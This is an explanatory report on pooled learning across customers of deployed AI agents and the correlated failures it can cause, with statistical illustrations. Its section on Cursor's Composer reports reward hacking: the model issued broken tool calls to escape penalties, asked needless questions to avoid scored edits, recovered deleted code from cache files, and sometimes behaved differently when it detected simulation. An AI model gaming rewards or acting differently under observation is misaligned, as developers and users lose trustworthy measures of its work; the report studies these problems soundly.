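# Learning across customers and correlated failure in deployed AI agents

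## How one customer's experience reaches another customer's agent

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model pursues a task in steps, planning, acting through software tools and using the results to continue. Companies use agents to answer support requests, write code and search records. The firms that sell agents rarely build a new one for each customer (the person or organisation an agent serves, also called a "tenant"). They typically start from the same *base model*, a trained language model that has not yet been adapted to any customer. Some firms also use *pooling*, which combines the experience of many customers to improve what all of them receive. Pooling can give a new customer knowledge it could not have gathered alone, but it can also spread an error to everyone who uses the shared part.

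Suppose two online shops rent the same support agent. The first shop refunds every return at once, so the agent promises same-day refunds on hundreds of its tickets, and the buyers are satisfied. The second shop refunds buyers only after its staff have inspected the goods. When a buyer writes to the second shop about returning a pair of boots, the agent promises a refund that day. It learned this rule from the first shop's tickets, where the rule was correct, and nobody attacked the system or fed it false data.

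The example is hypothetical, but the arrangement behind it is ordinary. The software company Intercom trains the models behind Fin, its customer-support agent, on de-identified data from past interactions. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026) reports that a single in-house model runs about 100% of Fin's English chat and email conversations. Together, these facts establish a path from one company's tickets to another company's answers. A refund rule could travel such a path as a change in the model's weights, as a stored record, or as part of the starting assumptions of a new customer's agent. None of this is evidence that Fin makes the refund mistake, and Fin draws its answers from each company's own knowledge base and policies, which should guard against it.

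### Through the weights of a global model

A *global model* is a single model that serves all customers and that its developer updates with data from many of them. The update often uses reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a score, the *reward signal*, makes some outputs more likely and others less. The developer's software converts users' reactions into scores. It may record, for example, whether a buyer thanks the agent, complains or asks for a human, or whether a programmer keeps or deletes the agent's edit. A training program then changes the weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer tests the new version and releases it to customers if the results are good enough. Cursor, a maker of coding software, can complete this cycle in about five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time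 RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues).

In the refund case, the first shop's buyers react well to the promise of a same-day refund, so the promise earns a high score. The score alone doesn't show whose policy made the promise correct. Training therefore makes the promise more likely in any conversation that resembles those tickets, and only the second shop's own instructions discourage its agent from making the same promise.

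However, one shop among thousands would barely change the weights, since each update averages over a great deal of feedback. Changes to the weights mostly spread habits that many customers have in common, so the customer most at risk is one whose rules differ from the majority's. The error could also arise with no such shop in the data, because buyers may like to hear that money is on its way, whatever the policy. A model that raises its score by promising money is *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward in a way that does not serve the developer's purpose in setting it.

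### Through a shared memory or skill store

Experience can also spread while the weights stay fixed. A *shared memory* holds records of past interactions that an agent reuses for different users, so what changes is the text the model receives before it answers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, describe the mechanism with three operations, here in slightly simplified notation:

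write: S′ = W(S, u, x, y, a)

read: z = R(S′, v, x′)

act: (y′, a′) = f(v, x′, z)

S is the store before the interaction. User u makes request x, the agent gives answer y and takes actions a, and the write operation W adds a trace of the interaction to the store, producing S′. Later, another user, v, makes request x′. The read operation R picks out z, the part of the store that seems relevant, and the agent function f produces the new answer and actions from x′ and z.

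Their example concerns a database of patients. One user asks how many patients there were "last year" and explains that this means the past twelve months. The agent answers correctly and saves the interpretation. A later user asks the same question but means the calendar year, and gets a wrong number with no warning. Yang and colleagues call this *unintentional cross-user contamination*, in which information that was valid for one user harms another because the agent applies it outside its original context. They also reproduced this failure in experiments. The refund rule fits the description closely. The write step saves "pay refunds at once" without the condition "at this shop", and the read step retrieves the entry when a similar ticket arrives from the other shop.

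Here a single record is enough because nothing is averaged, and it can take effect as soon as the agent saves it. But it affects only requests for which the system retrieves it. An engineer who finds the record can also delete it, which nobody can do with a rule that training has spread across a model's weights.

Some systems store *skills*, which are procedures in text or code that an agent can load to carry out a kind of task. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillClaw*, built a system that revises such a store from everyone's work:

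1. Each user's agent records its sessions, including tool calls and error messages, and uploads them.
2. The system groups the sessions by the skill they used, so that successes and failures of one skill in different hands lie side by side.
3. A separate agent, the "evolver", studies each group and either refines the skill, creates a new one or leaves things as they are.
4. Overnight, the system runs the old and the new version on tasks from the day's interactions, and a model compares the results.
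5. If the new version does better, all agents receive it for the next day.

Ma and colleagues demonstrated this mechanism on a small scale, in a simulated deployment with eight users over six days. A skill that passes the nightly test reaches every agent at once, so in that respect it is more like a new global model than a single note in a memory.

Agents can share procedures while keeping each customer's particulars private. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives each user a private store of preferences alongside the common pool of experience. A language model first edits the user's own record of what worked, with instructions to replace specific values with blanks and with advice on which preference to look up. Only accepted edits go on to the pool. In the refund case, the pool would hold "check when this company pays before naming a date", and the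 second shop's private store would supply the answer. The preference stores are strictly separated because the software fixes whose store the agent may search. But keeping particulars out of the common pool depends on a language model following its instructions, so a shop's private rule might still end up there.

### Through a shared prior

A new customer has little history of its own, so its agent can start with a *shared prior*, a set of assumptions learned from many customers and used until the customer's own data outweigh them. Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer relations, uses one in Einstein, its family of AI features. According to the trade site Salesforce Ben, a company with too few records to train a model for scoring sales opportunities gets a global model until it has enough data.

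The procedure has three steps. The provider computes a statistic across many customers, say the average number of days a shop takes to pay a refund. It also measures how much shops differ from one another. It then gives the newcomer the shared average and corrects it as the newcomer's own cases come in. Statisticians call the gradual version of this correction *partial pooling*:

estimate = w × (the customer's own average) + (1 − w) × (the shared average)

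w = n / (n + s²/t²)

Here n is the number of observations from the customer, s² is the variance within a customer (how much one shop's refund times scatter around its own average), and t² is the variance between customers (how much the shops' true averages differ). As estimates of the customer's true value, the average of its n observations has error variance s²/n and the shared average has error variance t². Weighting each average by the inverse of its error variance gives the formula for w. The derivation assumes that the shared average and both variances are known, and that the new customer is a typical draw from the same population as the others.

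Suppose s² = 10, t² = 1, the shared average is 5 days, and the new shop's own refunds average 8 days. After two refunds, w = 2/12, or 1/6, and the estimate is 5.5 days, still close to the shared average. After ninety, w = 90/100, or 0.9, and the estimate is 7.7 days. The shared average and the shop's own average count equally when n = s²/t², which here is ten refunds.

By the same formula, if a fault in the pooled data shifts the shared average by 3 days, every customer's estimate shifts by (1 − w) × 3 days, which is 2.5 days for the shop with two refunds and 0.3 days for the shop with ninety. New customers gain the most from the prior but are also the most exposed to its errors, and their estimates all shift in the same direction at the same time.

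Actual products may blend less smoothly. The arrangement Salesforce Ben describes resembles a switch, with w at 0 until the customer has enough data and at 1 afterwards. John Ball, speaking as general manager of Einstein, told ITBusiness.ca about something closer to a blend, in which a customer who opts in learns from the others on the platform and gets a customised model "on top of that". This customisation is an example of *local adaptation*, which means adjusting an agent to one customer using that customer's own data.

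A language model doesn't explicitly assign a weight of 0.9 to a shop's refund policy and 0.1 to the habits of other shops, and ninety examples in its instructions may not influence it more than one clear sentence would. The formula models the shared prior. It is only an analogy for trained weights and shared memories, but it helps show that local evidence has to overcome a common starting point.

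### Correlated and cascading failure

Failures of many agents are *correlated* when they coincide more often than independent failures would. The difference can be large.

In experiments reported in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents running on the same model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. Both failed on 36.3% of missions. If the failures had been independent, that figure would have been 14.6%, the product of the two rates. In nine out of ten missions where at least one agent failed, both did.

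A *cascading* failure spreads from one agent to another as they interact, without a common cause. For example, the support agent wrongly tells a bookkeeping agent that a refund is due, the bookkeeping agent pays it, and a stock agent writes off boots that never came back. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for an Australian government department, traces such chains to one agent accepting another's faulty output as valid input. Correlated failure doesn't require interaction. Two shops' agents may make the same false promise on the same day without ever exchanging a message, because both run on the same updated model.

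Reid and colleagues recommend several controls, including fixed formats for the messages between agents, which make a faulty handover easier to catch. Such formats don't help with agents that never communicate. For those, the relevant control is using different models, which also has limits. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, the association between failures was weakest for agents that worked in parallel on models from different vendors. Even for these agents, the odds of one failing were about 18 times higher when the other had failed, presumably because some missions are hard for any model.

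Cascading and correlated failures can be difficult to tell apart in practice. When one agent hands its work to another, a failure of the first spoils the second's input, so both can fail even if they share no weakness. The two kinds of failure can also reinforce each other. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent with the same base model as the sender tends to have the same blind spots, so it is less likely to correct the sender's error. Failures from a shared memory can fit both descriptions. When one agent reads the bad refund record that another wrote, this looks like the start of a cascade. Once a hundred agents have read that record, their failures are correlated because they have a common cause.

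### Errors from the start and errors from an update

An error may be in the base model from the beginning. If the base model had learned from its original training text that shops refund immediately, both shops' agents would have made the false promise from the first day, and neither shop's tickets would have caused it. Nobody would notice a sudden change, and there would be no earlier version of the agent without the error to restore.

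A later update can be compared with the version before it. *Drift* is a change in the behaviour of a shared model, memory or prior away from what its makers or users intend. It can happen in a single update or build up over many small ones. For example, a single update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model too flattering, so OpenAI withdrew the update. Jackson and colleagues test each new version before release because it may be worse than the last "in unexpected ways". A developer can also use a *staged release*, giving the update to a small share of users first and widening it if measurements stay good, or a *rollback*, which returns all users to an earlier version.

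Agents on the same base model can fail together even if their developer never learns anything from customers, so a high rate of joint failure between them measures the harm from sharing a model rather than from pooling customers' data. Pooling adds to that harm when the data introduce new errors and updates spread them quickly. Intercom reports that when it moved Fin to its new model, the share of issues the agent resolved for one large gaming company rose from 68% to 75% overnight. An update that made the agent worse would have taken effect just as quickly.

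### Who contributes and who inherits

A customer may contribute data, receive updates, do both or do neither. Salesforce's *Debunking Myths* says that, for the few predictive features that support global models, Salesforce trains those models on anonymised data from customers who have not opted out and makes them available across its platform. A customer who has not opted out and uses the models both contributes data and receives updates.

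Intercom excludes certain existing customers from the training of Fin's models: those with a business associate agreement (a contract that United States law requires for handling health data), those whose workspace it hosts in the European Union or Australia, and those to whom it has previously granted an opt-out. Since nearly all English chat and email conversations ran on one model, many of these customers probably use a model trained without their tickets. Their practices would then be missing from its training data, and the model may fit their rules worst.

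A customer can also contribute data to global models without using them. A Salesforce customer who opts out stops supplying new data and works with a model that Salesforce trains only on that customer's data, but Salesforce may keep the anonymised data it has already used and retrain global models on it.

Finally, a customer may do neither. Salesforce states that Agentforce, its platform for AI agents, does not rely on global models, and that its generative features use pre-trained models with the customer's own prompts and data. One shop's refund rule would therefore not reach another shop through the training of a global model. Two Agentforce customers whose agents run on the same pre-trained model would still share any errors that model had from the start.

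## The case for pooling experience across customers

People who build pooled systems argue mainly that a single customer provides too little evidence to judge changes to an agent. One shop handles too few refund disputes, and one programmer rejects too few edits, to show whether a change helped or the results were luck. Data from thousands of customers is enough to find improvements that no customer could find alone, and each customer then gets the better agent without extra work. Cursor has published an unusually detailed account of a commercial agent that learns this way.

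### Learning from real users at Cursor

Composer is Cursor's own model for writing and editing code. Developers usually train such models on simulated tasks, in which software sets up a project, lets the model work on it and scores the result. Training on real sessions avoids two problems with simulation. First, Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. A simulated user may accept an edit that a real programmer would delete, and training then rewards the wrong behaviour. Second, in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says the model can sometimes detect that its environment is simulated and behave differently than it does with customers.

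Cursor's loop follows the cycle described earlier, from users' reactions through reward signals, new weights and tests to release. Each round uses billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from the sessions of people who use Auto, a setting in which Cursor picks the model for them. Before release, Cursor tests the new version for significant losses of quality, partly with its own benchmark, CursorBench. Users' sessions with the new version then supply the data for the next round. A round takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in one day.

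The tests resemble real work fairly closely. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that CursorBench consists of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. The median request is only 390 characters long and requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two widely used public benchmarks. But the tasks reflect how one engineering team works, so a version that became worse for customers who work differently could still pass.

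The rapid releases are part of the training method. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains why, using Tab, the Cursor feature that suggests a programmer's next edit and the first product the company trained in this way. The method relies on a result called the policy gradient theorem:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s, θ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for the state of the user's code, a for the model's action, R for the reward, and π for the probability that the model takes action a in state s. J is the average reward, and ∇J is the direction in which a small change in the weights raises J fastest. Cursor can estimate the right-hand side by averaging over its records. Each recorded action pushes the weights towards or away from repeating it, in proportion to its reward. However, the average E is taken over the current model's actions. Once the weights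 change, the old records come from a different model, and Cursor has to release the new one to users to get fresh data. For Tab, which handles over 400 million requests a day, releasing a version and collecting the next batch of data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

Jain also gives a simplified version of Tab's reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

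0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training favours making no suggestion when p is lower. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

For Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test, which compares outcomes between users given different versions. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3%. The first two gains are modest, and all three are the company's own figures, published without baseline rates or margins of error. Composer's CursorBench score later rose from 44.2% for version 1.5 to 61.3% for Composer 2, after further training on code and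 reinforcement learning on simulated tasks. The benchmark and the A/B test measure different things, but learning from real users seems to refine a trained model more than it replaces the earlier training.

Pooling also has its clearest advantage when gains are small. Suppose users send a dissatisfied follow-up in 10% of sessions, and that rate falls by 3.13%, to 9.69%. Cursor would need about 140,000 sessions in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Few customers could collect that many on their own. Training faces the same difficulty. Jackson and colleagues describe the signal from real users as noisy and say that it takes large batches of data to make progress.

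Still, the A/B test compares a newer model with an older one, not pooled learning with separate learning, and the average gain of 2.28% could include losses for some customers. Jackson and colleagues are themselves exploring versions of Composer for organisations whose code differs from the general pattern.

### Two reward hacks and how Cursor found them

Training on live feedback gives a model many opportunities for reward hacking, because any flaw in how the developer collects, converts or scores the feedback can reward bad behaviour. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer.

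The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded examples with broken calls from the training data. Composer then began to issue broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. The formula above suggests how this could happen. Genuine attempts at hard tasks usually failed and earned a negative reward, so training made them less likely. Since broken calls earned no penalty, their share of the model's behaviour could grow. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as failures.

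The second involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so a bad edit could lower the score but unwritten code could not. Composer learned to ask a question when an edit was risky. This is useful when a request is ambiguous, but the habit spread well beyond those cases. Tab's reward limits this kind of caution, because a suggestion with more than a 25% chance of success gets a higher reward on average than holding back. Jackson and colleagues say that a quirk in Composer's reward kept its incentive to hold back from reversing in this way. The rate of edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward.

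They draw an optimistic lesson from these cases. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark reveals the cheating. Real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack is in effect a "bug report" about the training system. If the reward captures what users want, raising it improves the model.

The argument depends mostly on that condition. A hack can only serve as a bug report if users notice the fault and their reaction lowers the reward for the behaviour that caused it. In Cursor's first case, users may well have noticed the failed tasks, but the discarded examples could not affect the reward. In the second, the reward did not penalise needless questions, and the company found the problem by watching a statistic. Neither account includes a user complaint. The two cases show that a developer who watches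 a live system closely can repair its reward, which is a weaker claim than that users expose the hacks.

Simulations are also better protected against reward hacking than the argument implies. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes reward hacks in simulated tasks. In some of these tasks, the model has to rebuild a feature that an agent has deleted from a project. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a type checker's leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor found both hacks using automated monitoring agents, without involving customers.

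Real users would miss some faults altogether. One is the false refund promise, which pleases the buyer who hears it. A programmer may also keep an edit that contains a security hole because the code appears to work. Composer typically receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a bug that surfaces a month later comes too late to affect that edit's score. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished result rather than a single edit. Even then, users will be a poor check on faults that please them or stay hidden, though a good one on faults that annoy them quickly.

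### Finding better procedures in many users' sessions

Pooling can also help diagnose faults in a stored skill. Ma and colleagues, whose SkillClaw system revises shared skills every night, argue that one user rarely supplies enough evidence to separate a generally useful fix from one that suits only that user. When several people use the same skill on different tasks and machines, some sessions succeed and others fail. Comparing these sessions can help the agent that edits the skills find where the procedure breaks and decide which parts to keep and which to change.

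One example is an agent that searches a user's workplace messages for things the user still has to do. The original agent retrieved every message in full and found the messaging tool's network port by trial and error. The revised skill contains the correct port and tells the agent to scan short previews first, so later users' agents can skip the failed attempts.

Ma and colleagues tested the system on WildClawBench, a set of 60 agent tasks in six categories, and reported results for four of those categories. They simulated eight users, whose agents all ran on the model Qwen3-Max.

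| Category | Score on day 1 | Score on day 6 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.01% | 60.34% | 6.33 |
| Search and retrieval | 22.73% | 34.55% | 11.82 |
| Creative synthesis | 11.57% | 21.80% | 10.23 |
| Safety and alignment | 24.00% | 32.00% | 8.00 |

The accepted changes were mostly practical, such as an instruction to confirm that a file exists before reading it and a fallback for when a code repository rejects an agent's login. The nightly check accepted new or revised skills on six of the 19 occasions it considered them, counting each category separately.

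The log of these decisions also gives reason to doubt part of the gains. In search and retrieval, the score rose from 30.00% to 34.55% on the fourth day, although the agents had the same skills as on the third. The entire 8-point gain in safety and alignment appeared on the fifth day, again after a night with no new skill. If scores can move by 4.5 to 8 points with unchanged skills, chance could account for the 6.33-point gain in social interaction. The daily scores also never fall, apparently because the system carries forward its best result, so a lucky measurement would stay in the record.

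In a smaller experiment on three custom tasks, one round of skill revision raised the average score from 30.4% to 72.5%. The score for saving a report rose from 28.3% to 100%, because the new skill supplied details the agent had lacked, such as the required location or format. The score for extracting deadlines rose only from 41.1% to 48.0%. Ma and colleagues conclude that skills help most when an agent is missing part of a procedure, and less when the task depends on finer reasoning.

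Neither experiment includes a comparison group in which each user's agent learned only from that user's sessions. The results therefore support revising skills, but they don't directly test whether pooling the sessions is better. One user's agent could probably have learned on its own to check whether a file exists. Pooling would have spared the other seven users the same failure, but the experiments don't measure the size of that benefit.

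### What a shared prior gives a new customer

For a shared prior, it is possible to calculate the benefit exactly. In the earlier refund example, the variance within a shop was 10 and the variance between shops was 1. A new shop that relies only on its own n refunds estimates its average refund time with an error variance of 10/n. If the shop also uses a correct prior, partial pooling reduces the error variance to

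1 / (n/s² + 1/t²) = s² / (n + s²/t²)

With these numbers, that is 10/(n + 10). The prior counts the same as ten additional refunds, however many the shop has already recorded.

| Refunds recorded | Error variance, own data only | Error variance with a correct prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no estimate possible | 1.00 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 0.111 | 0.100 |

The square root of the variance gives the typical error in days. After two refunds, the prior cuts this error from about 2.2 days to 0.9. After ninety, the error falls only from 0.33 to 0.32, so an established customer gains almost nothing. A prior centred on the wrong value would add error instead.

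The table assumes that the provider already knows the true average across all shops, but in practice the provider has to estimate it from earlier customers. An estimate based on N shops with ninety refunds each has an error variance of (1 + 10/90)/N. The first few dozen customers provide most of the benefit, since the new shop's error variance after two refunds is about 0.98 with five earlier shops, 0.86 with twenty-five and 0.83 with a thousand.

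Experiments on real choices also suggest that a small number of earlier users can be enough. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, studied software that predicts which option a new user will choose, such as a train or a car, or one of two credit cards. They used seven datasets, most of them from surveys, and tested the predictions on 100 people from each. The software started from one of three priors:

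- an uninformed prior, which contained no information about people's preferences
- a language model's guess about the new user's preferences, for example how much a traveller would pay to save an hour
- a population prior, which the researchers fitted to the choices of other people in the same dataset

On the credit-card data, before the software had data on any of the new user's choices, the uninformed prior predicted 51.0% of choices correctly, about the same as chance. The language model's guess predicted 62.7% correctly, and the population prior 74.1%. The population prior was more accurate than the guess on six of the seven datasets and about as accurate on the seventh, which concerned beer. On the credit-card data, its lead over the guess shrank from 11.4 percentage points to 7.0 once the software had data on eleven of the user's choices, as the theory would predict.

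Arcanjo and colleagues then fitted population priors to smaller groups to see how many earlier users were needed to outperform the language model. It took between about 6 and 38 users, depending on the dataset, when measured by log-loss, a score that penalises confident mistakes heavily. When measured by accuracy, about six or fewer were enough on every dataset except beer, which needed about 65. Priors fitted to very small groups could do worse than the language model's guess, as happened with fewer than about six Chinese car buyers, where the prior was badly overconfident.

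The people in the study chose among a few listed options, whereas an agent's work is usually less structured. The method also requires earlier users who are similar to the new one and faced a similar decision. Within those limits, the study supports using other customers' data to help a new customer, but it doesn't show that a provider needs data from everyone. How much pooling a provider can justify depends on what it is trying to learn. A few dozen willing customers might be enough to estimate a typical preference, whereas detecting a 3% change in dissatisfaction could take hundreds of thousands of sessions.

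### Corrections reach everyone too

A shared system can spread a correction as quickly as it spreads a fault. When Cursor changed how it scored broken tool calls, it could pass the benefit to Composer's users in the next versions of the model, without customers having to report the problem or install anything. In SkillClaw, a corrected skill reaches every agent the next day. If each customer had a separately trained agent, the provider would have to repair each one separately, and customers who had not noticed the fault might keep it for months.

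Pooling can also speed up discovery. Suppose a fault appears in one task out of 10,000, and a customer gives its agent 100 tasks a day. That customer would see the fault about once every 100 days and might dismiss it as a fluke. A thousand such customers would together see it about ten times a day, and a provider that compares their records could recognise the pattern within a week. As with reward hacks, this works only if the fault leaves a trace in the records.

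The value of a fast correction depends on where the fault came from. If the fault was in the base model from the start, separate learning would not have protected anyone, and pooling can help every customer get rid of it sooner. If pooling introduced the fault, a fast correction only restores what customers had before, whereas separate learning would have confined the fault to the customer whose data caused it.

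A provider can also distribute corrections without pooling customer data. Cursor's engineers fixed the two reward hacks by changing the scoring themselves, and a provider that never trains on customer records can still replace the base model for all its customers at once. The case for pooling is therefore strongest for faults that can be seen only by comparing many customers' sessions.

Fixing a fault can take longer than Cursor's five hours. Those hours cover collecting data, training, testing and release, but someone first has to find the fault and work out its cause. Once the reward is corrected, undoing a habit may also take several rounds of training, whereas a corrected skill takes effect the next time an agent loads it.

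A correction can also be wrong for some of the customers who receive it. If the provider responds to the false refund promises by training the agent never to name a date, the second shop's problem disappears, but the first shop loses an answer that was right for its buyers. An update also can't recover refunds an agent has already paid.

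## The case that pooling makes failures coincide

The benefits of pooling depend on the shared part being right, or on the provider correcting it quickly. When it is wrong, the customers who rely on it are wrong in the same way at the same time. This can do extra harm even if each customer fails no more often than before. The three illustrations below use invented numbers to show how. Research on *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, explains why firms may choose to share an algorithm even when they would do better using separate ones.

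### Illustration 1: everyone inherits the same error

In the refund example, the variance is 10 within a shop and 1 between shops, so partial pooling gives a shop's own average the weight w = n/(n + 10), where n is the shop's number of refunds. If faulty data shift the shared average by d days, every shop's estimate moves by (1 − w)d in the same direction. A 3-day shift moves the estimate by 2.5 days for a shop with two refunds and by 0.3 days for a shop with ninety.

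Would a shop be better off ignoring such a prior? The error of its estimate has three parts:

error = w × (chance error in the shop's own average) + (1 − w) × (true shared average − shop's true value) + (1 − w) × d

The chance error and the gap between this shop and the typical one are independent and average zero. Together they contribute the error variance of an estimate with a correct prior, s²/(n + s²/t²). The shift contributes its own square:

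expected squared error = s²/(n + s²/t²) + (1 − w)²d²

For the shop with two refunds, a 3-day shift gives 0.83 + 6.25 = 7.08, compared with 5 from its own data alone. For the shop with ninety, it gives 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19, compared with 0.11. Setting the expected squared error equal to s²/n, the error variance of the shop's own average, gives the shift at which pooling stops paying:

d² = t² + s²/n

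| Refunds recorded | Squared error, own data only | With a correct prior | With a prior 3 days off | Pooling stops paying at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.00 | 0.83 | 7.08 | 2.45 days |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 1.41 days |
| 90 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 1.05 days |

The new shop has the largest error, but it also has the most reason to accept an imperfect prior, because two refunds are poor evidence. Shops typically differ by about a day, so the shared average would have to be badly wrong before the new shop lost by using it. This is consistent with a comparison by Samaniego and Reneau, reviewed in *A Note on the Comparison of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches* (Neath and Langenfeld, 2012), which found that estimates built on a prior work well in a broad range of situations. The established shop should leave the pool at a much smaller error, although it loses little by staying.

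An estimator may also need significantly more data to overcome an incorrect prior, according to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017). With a 3-day shift, the inherited error stays larger than the typical random error until a shop has recorded 80 refunds.

A provider can reduce this problem by giving the prior less weight when a customer's data contradict it. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) does this for A/B tests at Meta, where each experiment corresponds to a customer. For a shop whose own average is exactly right, the paper's formula would cut the effect of the 3-day shift from 2.5 days to 2.0 after two refunds, and from 0.3 to 0.13 after ninety. But when the shop's average and the prior are less than about 1.7 days apart, the formula gives the prior more weight than ordinary partial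 pooling does. The method therefore protects customers better against a large, sudden fault than against a small drift.

Across 1,000 shops with two refunds each, the random errors are positive in some shops and negative in others, so they nearly cancel, leaving an average of about 0.03 days. The inherited error stays at 2.5 days however many shops there are.

### Illustration 2: averaging over many agents stops helping

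People often rely on errors cancelling out. An insurer expects one client's bad month to coincide with another's good month, and a firm may average several agents' answers to the same question. This helps less when the errors are correlated.

Suppose each of N agents makes an error with variance v, and every pair of errors has correlation r. A correlation of 0 means that the errors have no linear relationship, and a correlation of 1 means that they always move together. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances of size v and N(N − 1) covariances of size rv, so

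variance of the average = [Nv + N(N − 1)rv] / N² = v[1 + (N − 1)r] / N

If the agents were independent, the variance would be v/N. The *effective number of independent agents* is the number of independent agents whose average would be as reliable as that of the correlated ones. Setting v/N_eff equal to the variance above gives

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

For 1,000 agents with r = 0.1, this is 1,000/100.9, or about 9.9. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an agent fails. In that case v = p(1 − p), where p is the probability of failure.

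| Correlation r | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

As the number of agents grows, the effective number approaches 1/r but never passes it. Even a correlation of 0.001, too small to notice by comparing two agents, reduces 1,000 agents to an effective number of about 500. Real correlations can be much higher. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine language models from seven families had about two effective votes.

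The refund example shows how such a correlation can arise. Suppose the shift in the shared average is random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.05 days. With pooling, a shop with ninety refunds then has an expected squared error of 0.11, the same as if it had used only its own data. But a tenth of that error variance now comes from the shift that all shops share, so the errors of any two such shops have a correlation of 0.1. No shop could detect this correlation by checking its own results, yet it makes the errors of 1,000 shops cancel only as well as those of ten shops with independent errors.

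Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, likewise split each agent's error into a shared part and an independent part, for agents that share a base model. Giving the more reliable agents more weight reduces the independent part but leaves the shared part unchanged. This follows from the algebra, so it doesn't depend on their experiments, which covered only one model and one type of task.

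The effective number has limits as a summary. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) cautions that its ceiling of 1/r holds when all pairs are equally correlated, but is not a general bound. If a provider adds customers whose agents share nothing with the existing ones, the average correlation falls and the effective number can keep rising. The formula is also for averages, not majority votes. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) analyses agents that all copy one common answer with some probability and otherwise answer independently. When they answer independently, adding agents still improves their majority vote, even though the effective number has almost stopped growing.

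### Illustration 3: the same average, a much worse day

Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers, and each customer's agent has a 1% chance of a serious failure each day. If the failures are independent, an average of 10 agents fail per day, and more than 21 fail on fewer than one day in a thousand.

Now suppose there is a 0.1% chance each day that a bad shared update makes every agent fail. On all other days, each agent fails independently with a probability of about 0.9%. The expected number of failures is

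0.001 × 1,000 + 0.999 × 9.01 = 10

Each customer's own risk is still 1%, but one day in a thousand now has 1,000 failures. The correlation between any two customers' failures is about 0.1, which gives an effective number of ten independent customers.

A thousand days is less than three years, and a provider that updates more often could release a bad update sooner. If the risk were 0.1% per update instead of per day, a provider that released an update every five hours, the fastest pace Cursor reports, would expect one bad update in about seven months.

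The provider's records may also be falsely reassuring. There is a 69% chance that a whole year passes without the bad day. In such a year, about 9 agents fail per day instead of 10, so the shared system appears more reliable.

The correlation alone doesn't determine how bad the worst day is. Suppose instead that the 1,000 customers form ten separate groups of 100, and the agents in each group always fail together. The average correlation and the effective number are the same as with the bad update, but the pattern of failures is very different.

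| Arrangement | Average failures per day | Effective number | Days with 100 or more failures | Days when all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 10 | 1,000 | practically none | practically none |
| Rare bad update for everyone | 10 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Ten groups that fail as a block | 10 | 10 | about 1 in 10 | practically none |

These differences matter when preparing for failures. Suppose the provider employs enough support staff to resolve 25 failures a day. If failures were independent, more than 25 would occur on the same day less than once a century. After a bad update, the staff would face 1,000 cases at once, and about 9 new ones would still arrive each day, so clearing the backlog would take about two months. Customers would have trouble hiring temporary staff to help, because other firms with the same agent would be trying to hire them on the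 same day.

Reserves present the same problem. If each failure costs $10,000, the expected cost is $100,000 a day under all three arrangements. A reserve of $250,000 covers almost any day when failures are independent, but the bad update costs $10 million. A provider that bases its reserve on the average cost, or on a year of ordinary days, will not have enough to cover the bad update.

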